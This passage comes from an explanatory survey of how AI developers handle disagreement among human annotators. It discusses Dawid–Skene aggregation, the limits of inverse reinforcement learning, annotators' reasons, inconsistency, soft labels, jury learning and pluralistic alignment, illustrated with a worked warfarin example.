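Raw shares were closer in every case and improved quickly with more ratings, while Dawid–Skene improved much less. Nearly every rater in DICES-350 rated nearly every conversation, so missing data doesn't explain the gap. This kind of divergence heavily penalizes probabilities close to zero, but Dawid–Skene also did worse on a bounded measure that doesn't.

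Dawid–Skene gave one answer a probability above 99% for 92% of the conversations in DICES-990 and 98% of those in DICES-350. The probability can be this high even when many raters disagree. Suppose 12 of 20 raters call a conversation unsafe, and the model treats each rater as 80% accurate. Each vote changes the odds by a factor of four, and "unsafe" has four more votes than "safe", so the odds that the conversation is unsafe are $4^4 = 256$ to 1, a probability of 99.6%. With more raters and the same 60/40 split, the probability would be even higher.

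Kohli acknowledges that the comparison favours raw shares, because the target is also a set of raw shares. Dawid–Skene estimates which class is true, not how many people would choose it. Using its confusion matrices to predict the raters' answers might be a fairer test, but would only partly help. With two hidden classes, the model would predict nearly the same split for every conversation it confidently called unsafe, whether 65% or 95% of raters had said so.

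The model's confusion matrices estimate that raters recognised a truly unsafe conversation 78–83% of the time but a truly safe one only 50–61% of the time, which is close to guessing. Kohli attributes this to the model treating legitimate disagreement as incompetence. The ratings alone can't confirm this, because raters who overlooked a real danger would have produced the same pattern.

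## Telling an error from a different value

More ratings wouldn't show whether the raters in DICES had overlooked a danger or judged it acceptable. The same problem arises with demonstrators 7, 8 and 9, who may have believed their reassurance about warfarin, or may have known the risk and cared more about sparing the user worry. A developer needs to know which is true if the goal is to correct their mistakes and keep their values, but not if it is only to imitate them.

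*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a system learns to act to get a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. This requires an assumption about how people turn their values into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour even if this assumption is right, and that no simple assumption is completely right about people.

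### Why behaviour fits so many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. The reward function $R$ describes the person's values. The *planner* $p$ describes how the person turns values into behaviour, including any biases and reasoning faults. If $\pi$ is what the person would do in every situation, an explanation fits when

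$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose demonstrator 7 reassures one user about warfarin and tells another, whose friend has sudden chest pain, to call an ambulance. At least four explanations fit these two responses.

| Demonstrator | Values | Way of choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for each response actually written, 0 for any other | Picks the response with the highest value |
| Indifferent | 0 for every response | Writes these responses whatever the values are |
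| Perverse | −1 for each response actually written, 0 for any other | Picks the response with the lowest value |
| Mistaken | The friend's safety | Picks what seems safest, but believes that a few months without the pills are harmless |

All four demonstrators would write the same responses, but they need very different help. A system serving the rational demonstrator's values would keep reassuring people about warfarin. One serving the perverse demonstrator's values would do anything but that, and only the mistaken demonstrator would want a correction.

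Collecting demonstrations on more prompts doesn't help tell an error from a different value, because a researcher can extend either explanation to cover whatever the demonstrator writes next. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly how a person would behave in every situation, and prove that any reward function still fits that behaviour. This is because any reward function can be paired with a planner, a model of how the person turns values into actions, that produces the observed behaviour whatever the values are.

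#### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length $K$ of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Take any explanation that fits, including the true one. Running its planner on its values produces the behaviour $\pi$. A few more lines of code then turn $\pi$ into the rational explanation: give 1 to whatever $\pi$ does and 0 to everything else, and pick the highest. So

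$$K(\text{rational}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of those extra lines. The same argument covers the indifferent and perverse explanations, so all three are about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing the sign of both the values and the planner also takes only a few lines. The true explanation therefore has a twin of almost the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite and always chooses badly.

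The true explanation is probably longer than the three artificial ones, because it has to describe real human biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full explanation would have to cover why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The rest assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is very short.

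People do judge each other's mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An example would be that people who answer medical questions for a living don't usually want to hurt patients. With that assumption, the perverse demonstrator drops out. The theorem therefore doesn't make the problem hopeless, but it does mean that a developer has to bring in some assumption from outside the data. (Lang and Forré's method for correcting mistaken feedback does this too, by assuming that the developer knows what the annotators believed.)

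### When the assumed model of people is wrong

The most common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, also called Boltzmann-rational. They usually pick the best option, and the worse an option is, the less often they pick it:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total value the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models.

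In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which departures from such assumptions lead to wrong values. If a researcher assumes that people always choose the best option, any departure can do so. The noisy-rational assumption is safer, because the researcher can still identify the best course of action as long as people choose the best option more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes.

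Inferring the whole ranking is harder than inferring the favourite. Suppose a demonstrator thinks that warning the friend is best, respecting her decision second and reassuring her worst. Because the guidelines ask for a reassuring tone, the demonstrator writes these answers 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. A researcher who assumes noisy rationality would get the favourite right but put the other two in the wrong order. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the full ranking, this assumption is robust to only one kind of error, a wrong value of $\beta$.

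Under any of the standard assumptions, a researcher who misjudges what people believe about the consequences of their actions, or how much they discount the future, can infer the wrong values. In the warfarin data, demonstrators 7, 8 and 9 were wrong about a consequence, so a researcher who assumed that they understood the danger would conclude that they put reassurance above the friend's life. But Skalse and Abate use a strict standard, which requires the inferred values to lead to exactly the right best behaviour. They expect that small errors about beliefs or discounting would usually do only limited damage, though they didn't analyse this.

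Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, did study small errors. In the worst case, a tiny difference between how people behave and how the researcher thinks they behave can produce an enormous error in the inferred values. Their construction changes people's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset and almost nowhere else, which is unlikely to happen naturally. Under a smoothness condition, they prove a much more encouraging bound:

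$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred values, and the right side measures how far the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$ is from the real behaviour $\pi^*$. The constant $c$ describes how sharply behaviour responds to values. Halving the error in the model of people halves the upper limit on the average squared error in the values. The condition roughly requires that making an option more valuable never makes people less likely to choose it. The researchers found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, even though it sounds obvious.

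#### When irrationality is informative

A researcher who knows how someone is irrational can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. Suppose one demonstrator values safety slightly more than autonomy and another values it far more. If both always wrote the answer they thought best, both would tell the user to press the friend, and the researcher couldn't tell them apart. If they were noisily rational, so that a larger gap in value made the preferred answer more likely, gaps of 0.5 and 3 would lead them to write that answer 62% and 95% of the time.

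*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a driver's short-sightedness reveals their preference. A rational driver merges in the same way whether or not they like speed, because the same plan is best in both cases. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they like speed, but stays in lane if they don't. The paper also simulates eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems. For seven of them, an observer who understood the bias could infer values better from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour, for at least one strength of the bias.

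Treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational could give worse results than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the initial guess. But knowing the right kind of bias helped even when the observer had its strength slightly wrong. For the warfarin data, this suggests that a developer who knows that the guideline pushed people towards reassurance should use that knowledge, even without knowing exactly how strong the push was. The simulated people chose actions in simple environments, so the results apply to labels and free text only by analogy.

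### Asking for reasons

Researchers can learn more by asking annotators why they answered as they did. In theory, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because an explanation is also behaviour and a perverse demonstrator could lie. But asking works if annotators mostly mean what they write, which is a fairly modest assumption.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested the approach on category labels. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second was true, false or undetermined given the first. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, for a total of 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who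 chose it still accepted their own reason.

In one item, the first sentence gives a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second gives a price of up to five dollars. Some annotators chose "true", some "false" and some "undetermined". Later, everyone, including its writer, rejected the reason for "true". Everyone accepted the reasons for "undetermined", since knowing the lowest price isn't enough to work out the highest. The writer of the reason for "false" also withdrew it, although two of the other three annotators found it convincing.

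| Stage | Different labels per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round labels | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Only labels whose writers still accept their reasons | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Only labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accept | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By the researchers' definition, 37.6% of the items had at least one error. Yet people kept about two-thirds of the extra labels when they reviewed their own reasons, so a large part of the disagreement was deliberate. The proportions would differ in an ordinary dataset, because the researchers took their items from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* describes consistent individual tendencies in the same dataset, which also fits the view that much of the variation isn't accidental.

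A few annotators' judgments of the reasons for a label were also better for finding errors than a vote of 100 crowd workers. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how likely they were to be errors and scored each ranking by its average precision, which is higher when real errors come near the top. A random ranking would score 14.7%. Ranking labels by how many of the crowd workers had chosen them scored 32.5%, while ranking them by how many of the other three annotators accepted their reasons scored 46.5%. GPT-4, which also saw the reasons, scored 31.3%.

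#### What a second look can miss

People may withdraw a reason because they found someone else's more persuasive, not because they had made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. On a question of values, changing one's mind in this way doesn't correct an error.

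A settled misconception can be mistaken for a different value. A month later, Demonstrator 10 would probably still accept the reason for suggesting a newer blood thinner, and so would colleagues without training in cardiology. Relying on colleagues also risks treating minority views as errors, because a majority can reject a defensible reason simply because they don't share it.

Reasons are still valuable in these cases because someone else can check them. Demonstrator 7's reason would include the factual claim that a short break from warfarin is harmless, which a cardiologist could quickly reject. Demonstrator 4's reason, that the decision belongs to the friend, contains no such claim. The interviews with the three psychiatrists helped in a similar way by revealing priorities that weren't visible in their scores.

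The main obstacle is the time annotation takes. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes per item for all four combined. Judging reasons for a free-text demonstration would probably take longer, because one response contains many separate choices.

#### Letting language models write the reasons

Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, tried to reduce the cost by having four Llama and Qwen models write reasons for every possible label on the same 500 items, then score how well each reason supported its label. Three of the models gave reasons for all three labels on every item, while the human average was 1.76 labels per item. The scoring step removed only some of the extra labels.

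The researchers then tested whether removing errors improved training. They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to predict how 100 crowd workers had labelled other items. The F1 score measures how well a model picks the right label (higher is better). The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the workers' votes (lower is better).

| Human labels used for training | BERT, F1 | BERT, divergence | RoBERTa, F1 | RoBERTa, divergence |
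|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round labels | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Without errors that the annotators flagged | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Without errors that the largest Llama flagged | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

Removing the errors that people had found in their own work worsened both F1 and the divergence. Removing errors that a language model had flagged raised F1 in all 24 combinations of models and prompts, but worsened the divergence in 23 of them. Zuo and colleagues present this as a success for model-based checking. It could also mean that the language models removed some legitimate minority labels along with the errors, which would make a trained model better at choosing the most common label but worse at predicting how labels are distributed. The researchers warn that the method could marginalise minority perspectives.

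The test is also hard to interpret because the crowd workers' votes contain errors too. A model trained on error-free labels wouldn't predict those errors, so it could score worse even when its predictions are correct. And with only four annotators per item, deleting one label can change the training target a great deal.

### Classifying disagreements afterwards

When annotators haven't given reasons, researchers can try to infer why they disagreed from what they disagreed about. Xu and Jurgens sort possible causes by whether they come from the data (such as ambiguous wording), the task (such as unclear instructions), or the annotators. These causes can combine. For example, an ambiguous sentence may lead people from different backgrounds to different but consistent readings.

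*Diverging Preferences* is the best-known attempt to do this for chatbot responses. Zhang and colleagues found disagreement on over 30% of the comparisons overall, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference, and sorted the causes into ten categories. Besides the length, unclear prompts and faulty responses already mentioned, these include formatting, taste in creative writing and how much the response assumes the user already knows. In MultiPref, one of the study's two datasets, 20% of the sampled disagreements involved two responses that both refused the request or challenged its premise, but did so differently. The difference can matter because an annotator may agree with a refusal but find its tone preachy.

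Xu and colleagues summarise the study as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error. The figure seems to come from the "errors" category, which covered at most 24% of the sampled cases in either dataset. But that category is for mistakes in the chatbot's responses, such as invented facts. An annotator who overlooked an invented fact made an error, but not one who noticed it and still preferred the response, perhaps because the rest was much better.

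The ten categories also don't include mistakes, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher who sees only the responses and the votes can usually find a sensible reason for a disagreement that was really a mistake. The study is good evidence that annotators often have something reasonable to disagree about, but nothing in it, including the "under a quarter" figure, measures how often they made mistakes.

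### Answers that people make up on the spot

Some answers may be neither errors nor values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no opinion until someone asks for one. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. The researchers distinguish four kinds of response:

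- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task requires it.
- A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever happens to stand out.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the task or from inattention.
- A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across different wordings.

The researchers looked for these in two existing sets of ratings on 100-point scales. In one set, PRISM, people rated chatbot responses. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person rated an identical response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to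 a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or as evasive.

These shares describe only the answers that changed, so they don't show that 57% of all ratings reflect no real preference. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers call a changed rating a non-attitude when the content seems to give no basis for a preference. Nearly every changed rating of a greeting therefore counts as one. But the wider conversation may have differed between ratings, and a greeting might deserve a lower score if the user had already asked a question.

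The number of inconsistencies depends heavily on the counting method. In the main text, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart, but in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, the figure was 55% of about 44,000 pairs. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same response, and people who rate two different responses differently aren't being inconsistent.

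#### The effect of wording

In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words.

| Subject of the pair | Average rating of each version | Annotators whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, a bank | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Looking for security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
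| Defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, but the averages matter more for training. On the app prompts, individual annotators' scores changed a lot but in both directions, so the changes nearly cancelled out. On the reactor prompts, the average score moved by 15 points. Wording can therefore cause random error on one question and systematic error on another, and adding annotators would average out only the random error. Three pairs of prompts are too few to show how common either pattern is.

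### Careless people or hard questions?

Asking the same person the same question twice can separate firm disagreement from noise. If annotators split 60/40 over pressing the friend, two different annotators will agree 52% of the time. If each person has a firm view, they will repeat their own earlier answer nearly every time. If everyone is torn and leans 60/40, they will repeat it only 52% of the time.

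Someone's self-agreement can be low because they were careless or because they found the question hard. Including easy items among the repeats helps distinguish the two, as these invented figures show.

| Annotator | Easy items | Contested items |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 60% | 55% |
| Careful but undecided | 97% | 55% |
| Careful, with a settled view | 97% | 95% |
| Careful, with a settled misconception | 97% | 95% |

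Repeating items can't distinguish the last two rows, so a developer would still need reasons or an outside check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, an estimate near 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to spot a very careless annotator but not to rank ordinary ones.

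The existing evidence suggests that annotators are inconsistent more because the questions are hard than because they are careless. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. In PluriHarms, the same people rarely changed their ratings much on the harmless bank prompts but often did on the other two pairs, although ratings near the bottom of a scale also have less room to change. Annotators' age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted how inconsistent they were.

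#### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

The study's most striking result is that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This test used a different meaning of "inconsistent". PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers grouped its prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$

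$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{expected variance of a random group of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A low ratio means that an annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly. An annotator who gives 90 to everything about self-harm and 10 to everything about finance has a ratio of zero. Another who gives 90 to requests for ways to cause harm and 10 to requests for help, whatever the theme, has a ratio of about one. The second annotator seems to be reading more carefully but counts as less reliable under this measure.

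This could explain why the annotators with lower ratios also gave harsher ratings, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments bias the data towards permissiveness. But people who judge by theme may be rating innocent questions about sensitive subjects as harmful, and if so, removing everyone else would make the data worse. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right.

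The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so keeping only the consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much. To measure reversed verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. They counted 17 reversals with draws from only the consistent half and 11 with draws from only the inconsistent half, but don't explain how these counts produce the 18.6%. If that figure combines the two counts, removing inconsistent annotators alone would reverse about 11% of verdicts. They also leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

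This kind of filtering would be risky for questions of value even if inconsistency could be measured perfectly. Someone who changes their mind about whether to keep pressing the friend may have understood both sides better than someone who never wavers. If a company dropped the undecided annotators and most of the firm ones favoured pressing her, it would shift the data further in that direction without correcting any mistakes.

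## Keeping disagreement in the data and in the model

In *perspectivist annotation*, a company records each annotator's judgment and trains a model on the differences, instead of dropping annotators or merging their answers into one. Nearly all the research on this uses labels or ratings, so its lessons for free-text demonstrations are mostly indirect.

### From noise to an end in itself

Xu and colleagues describe three attitudes to disagreement, roughly in historical order. Early researchers worked on tasks such as finding names in a text. They assumed each item had one right answer and treated disagreement as *noise*. When the field moved on to subjects such as hate speech, some researchers began to treat disagreement as a *signal* that could improve their models. Xu and colleagues argue for the third attitude, in which preserving disagreement is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*).

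The argument from signal is that majority labels hide how badly a model serves everyone else. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, cite a classifier of toxic comments whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers properly counted the labels of people outside the majority. (An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.)

The argument for preserving disagreement for its own sake starts from chatbots' influence on their users. People now ask chatbots for practical advice, and Xu and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots can shift users' decisions and political beliefs. Some effects, such as political polarisation, may appear only when a great many people use the same systems. On this view, a developer who reduces a contested question to one answer does harm even if the model scores well.

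If minority labels make a model less accurate, someone who values disagreement only as a signal would drop them, while someone who values it for its own sake would keep them. But "accurate" usually means agreeing with the majority, so judging labels by accuracy already favours the majority's.

### Three objections

Some tasks need a single answer. A moderator, for example, has to remove a comment or leave it up. Xu and colleagues accept this but suggest keeping the disagreement in the reasoning, as courts do when they publish dissenting opinions alongside a binding judgment.

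A second objection is that keeping every view in a dataset also keeps every mistake. Five of the ten warfarin responses are wrong, and a model trained on all ten would learn the dangerous reassurance as readily as the advice to keep pressing. Xu and colleagues want to preserve only legitimate variation, but they acknowledge that separating it from error is difficult in practice. Perspectivist annotation therefore still needs methods for finding errors, such as asking annotators for their reasons. The research on inconsistent annotators also suggests that some recorded answers may not be stable views.

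The third objection is about who the annotators are. Three of the five demonstrators who got the medicine right (60%) would keep pressing the friend, but a share based on five people has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The company also chose those five people. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, and recommend defining a target population, recruiting by quota and reweighting the results. Suppose 70% of younger people and 40% of older people would press the friend. If 80% of the annotators are young, the raw share is 64%. If only half of the model's users are young, the reweighted share is 55%. Reweighting doesn't determine whether the target population should be users, patients or doctors.

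The choice of annotators can affect the trained model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate chatbot responses and fine-tuned separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Women also disagreed with one another a great deal (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38), as did men, so recruiting a few members of each group doesn't capture the range of views within it.

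### Soft labels

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on soft labels instead of single answers. If $p_{\text{hum}}(c \mid x_i)$ is the share who gave item $i$ the label $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \sum_c p_{\text{hum}}(c \mid x_i)\,\log p_\theta(c \mid x_i)$$

If the data keeps every annotator's answer, the loss is lowest when the model's probability for each answer matches the share of annotators who gave it. A majority vote changes a 60% share to 100%, so training pushes the model towards certainty in the majority's answer.

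Ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect if the developer treats each person's label as a separate training example. Either way, the share of annotators who chose each label has to be accurate. With three annotators, the share who answer yes to a yes-or-no question can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and Kohli's tests on DICES showed how far such small samples can differ from the full set of ratings.

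In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) compared soft labels with majority voting and with a separate classifier for each annotator. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on four labelling tasks. The table shows RoBERTa's results. Accuracy is agreement with the majority label, and distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the annotators' labels (lower is better).

| Task | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, soft labels | Distance, majority vote | Distance, soft labels |
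|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91.5% | 91.7% | 0.388 | 0.052 |
| Abusive language | 83.0% | 85.1% | 0.138 | 0.127 |
| Irony | 79.1% | 74.4% | 0.655 | 0.134 |
| Stance on a controversy | 46.8% | 58.3% | 0.281 | 0.085 |

Soft labels gave the smallest distance in all eight combinations of task and model, which is unsurprising because they were the training target. They gave the highest accuracy in only three of the eight.

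Soft labels did better on macro-F1, which weights each class equally, with the best score in seven of the eight combinations. On hate speech, RoBERTa scored 72 with soft labels and 49 with majority voting. About 91% of the posts weren't hate speech, so a model that labeled every post harmless would score about 48, which means the majority-vote model had barely learned to detect hate speech. Majority voting may have caused this by erasing flags raised by only one annotator, but better tuning might also have fixed it.

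### Predicting each annotator's answer

Soft labels record how many people disagreed but not who they were, so they don't show whether the same four people dissented every time or the group changed from item to item.

One way to keep this information is to give each annotator a *prediction head*, a small output layer on top of a shared network. The network turns the text into a vector $h(x_i)$, and annotator $j$'s head turns that vector into probabilities for that person's label $y_{ij}$:

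$$P(y_{ij} = c \mid x_i) = \text{softmax}\left(W_j\,h(x_i) + b_j\right)_c$$

For each item, the training loss is summed over only the annotators who labelled it. Everyone's labels update the shared network, but only annotator $j$'s labels update $W_j$ and $b_j$, the weights of that annotator's head. The trained model can predict how every annotator would label a new item. However, there is little data to train the head of an annotator who labelled few items, and a new annotator has no head.

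Alternatively, the developer can give the network the annotator's identity as an input. Gordon and colleagues combine three vectors, which represent the text, the annotator and the annotator's groups. The group vectors let the network share information between people with few labels, and the annotator's own vector captures how that person differs from the groups.

Large language models can do something similar without further training. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, used this procedure:

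1. Choose ten items that the annotator has already labelled.
2. Put these items and labels in a prompt, add a new item, and ask the model to predict this person's label.
3. Repeat this for each annotator.
4. Count the predicted labels to get a soft label.

The models learned individual annotators' habits. When rating whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, one annotator gave a score of 0 much more often than the others. The models reproduced this habit, and never predicted a 0 for two other annotators who rarely gave one.

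The models also often predicted that everyone would agree when people had split. In one exchange, someone recalls a time when a few small coins could last a day, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found the reply ironic, although it looks like a plain question. Ignatev and colleagues suggest that fully pluralistic models may be impossible. Their use of greedy decoding could also be partly responsible, since it can turn a 60/40 split into a unanimous prediction. Averaging the model's probabilities would have kept the split.

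### Choosing a jury

If a model predicts each annotator's ratings separately, a developer can decide after training whose judgment counts. In Gordon and colleagues' *jury learning*, the developer specifies the seats on a jury, such as six women and six men. The system then fills them with randomly drawn annotators, predicts each juror's rating and averages the results. It repeats this with many juries and returns the median verdict and the spread. Using the median limits the damage if the system predicts a few jurors' ratings wrongly, but not if its predictions for most jurors are wrong in the same way.

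Suppose a company needs one policy for the warfarin prompt and draws three-person juries from demonstrators 1 to 5. Seven of the ten possible juries would vote to press the friend, so that becomes the verdict. If demonstrators 4 and 5 were the only ones who took blood thinners, and the company reserved two seats for people who do, every jury would vote to leave the decision to the friend. Jury learning still overrules a minority, but the developer has to choose openly who forms the majority.

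Gordon and colleagues trained their system on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-White people was 2.9 times as high in these juries as among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications, which shows that the composition of the jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better.

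The system's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for every juror. It also predicted the annotators' average rating better, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41. The second result supports the argument from signal, because keeping individual labels helped even when the goal was a single score.

### How well models predict disagreement

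*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to predict disagreement in four labelling datasets. Fifteen teams predicted the spread of labels, each annotator's own label, or both. The table shows errors in predicting each annotator's label, where 0 is perfect. For the irony and inference datasets, the error is the share of wrong predictions, and for the other two it is the average distance from the annotator's actual rating, as a share of the scale.

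| Task | Annotators | Always guessing the most common label | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony, in nine languages | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Natural-language inference | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The systems did very well on the two datasets in which the same four people had labelled every item. Those datasets also include the annotators' written reasons, which most datasets lack and which the best systems used. On irony, only one team did significantly better than the simple guess.

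The three top-ranked systems for predicting the spread of labels all first predicted each annotator's labels and then pooled them. The winning team found that examples of an annotator's past labels helped a great deal, while demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller model, got better predictions when it included annotators' nationality and ethnicity. A person's past labels seem to be the better guide where they exist. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show how well the systems would predict the labels of new annotators.

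#### People with unusual views

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of ratings and yes-or-no labels. The algorithms made larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the mean squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared range of the scale. On a 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25. Leaving out any one family of algorithms didn't change the pattern. How much an annotator had labelled made no significant difference.

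Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that such algorithms tend to favour people with popular opinions. If so, a jury of simulated dissenters might resemble the majority more than the real dissenters would. But careless annotators also disagree with others more often, and no algorithm can predict random answers. The study doesn't separate careless annotators from real dissenters, so part of the effect may be noise.

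The researchers also advise dataset creators who want accurate predictions to consider giving annotators guidelines that increase agreement. This would help if annotators disagreed because the instructions were unclear. If they disagreed because their values differed, the guidelines could make them easier to predict by discouraging them from expressing their views.

### Whether reasoning helps

A model that reasons before it answers could consider how different people would see an item. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. Each model estimated what share of annotators would choose a given label.

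On the items that divided people most, the R1 models beat the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Yet asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem, judging by the average results for prompts without examples. On all five datasets, the R1 models did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step, but on four of them they did better than chat models that answered immediately.

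Ni and colleagues suggest that training on questions with one right answer makes it harder for models to consider several answers. They read 40 cases in which an R1 model and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the R1 model focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds.

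None of the language models did well on the divided items. The researchers had chosen items on which the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators, so a model that always answered "50%" would have been off by at most 17 percentage points. The models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 points.

Predicting which items people will disagree on was also difficult. In a random sample of chatbot preferences, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.23. On the other four datasets, a small model fine-tuned on thousands of human labels beat the best large model, but its correlation on chatbot preferences was 0.02. The large models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

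### Three aims for a model that writes text

Even if developers could predict perfectly who would disagree, they would still have to decide what a chatbot should write. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three aims. *Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of views a society considers acceptable.) *Steerable pluralism* means faithfully adopting a particular perspective on request. *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

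For the warfarin prompt, with demonstrators 1 to 5 as the reference, a model would respond as follows.

| Aim | What users receive |
|---|---|
| Overton | Every user learns that stopping is dangerous, then reads the case for pressing the friend and the case for telling her once and stepping back. |
| Steerable | A user who says the decision is the friend's gets help explaining the danger once. A user who wants to keep trying gets help persuading her. |
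| Distributional | About 60 out of 100 users read that they should press her, and about 40 that they should step back. |

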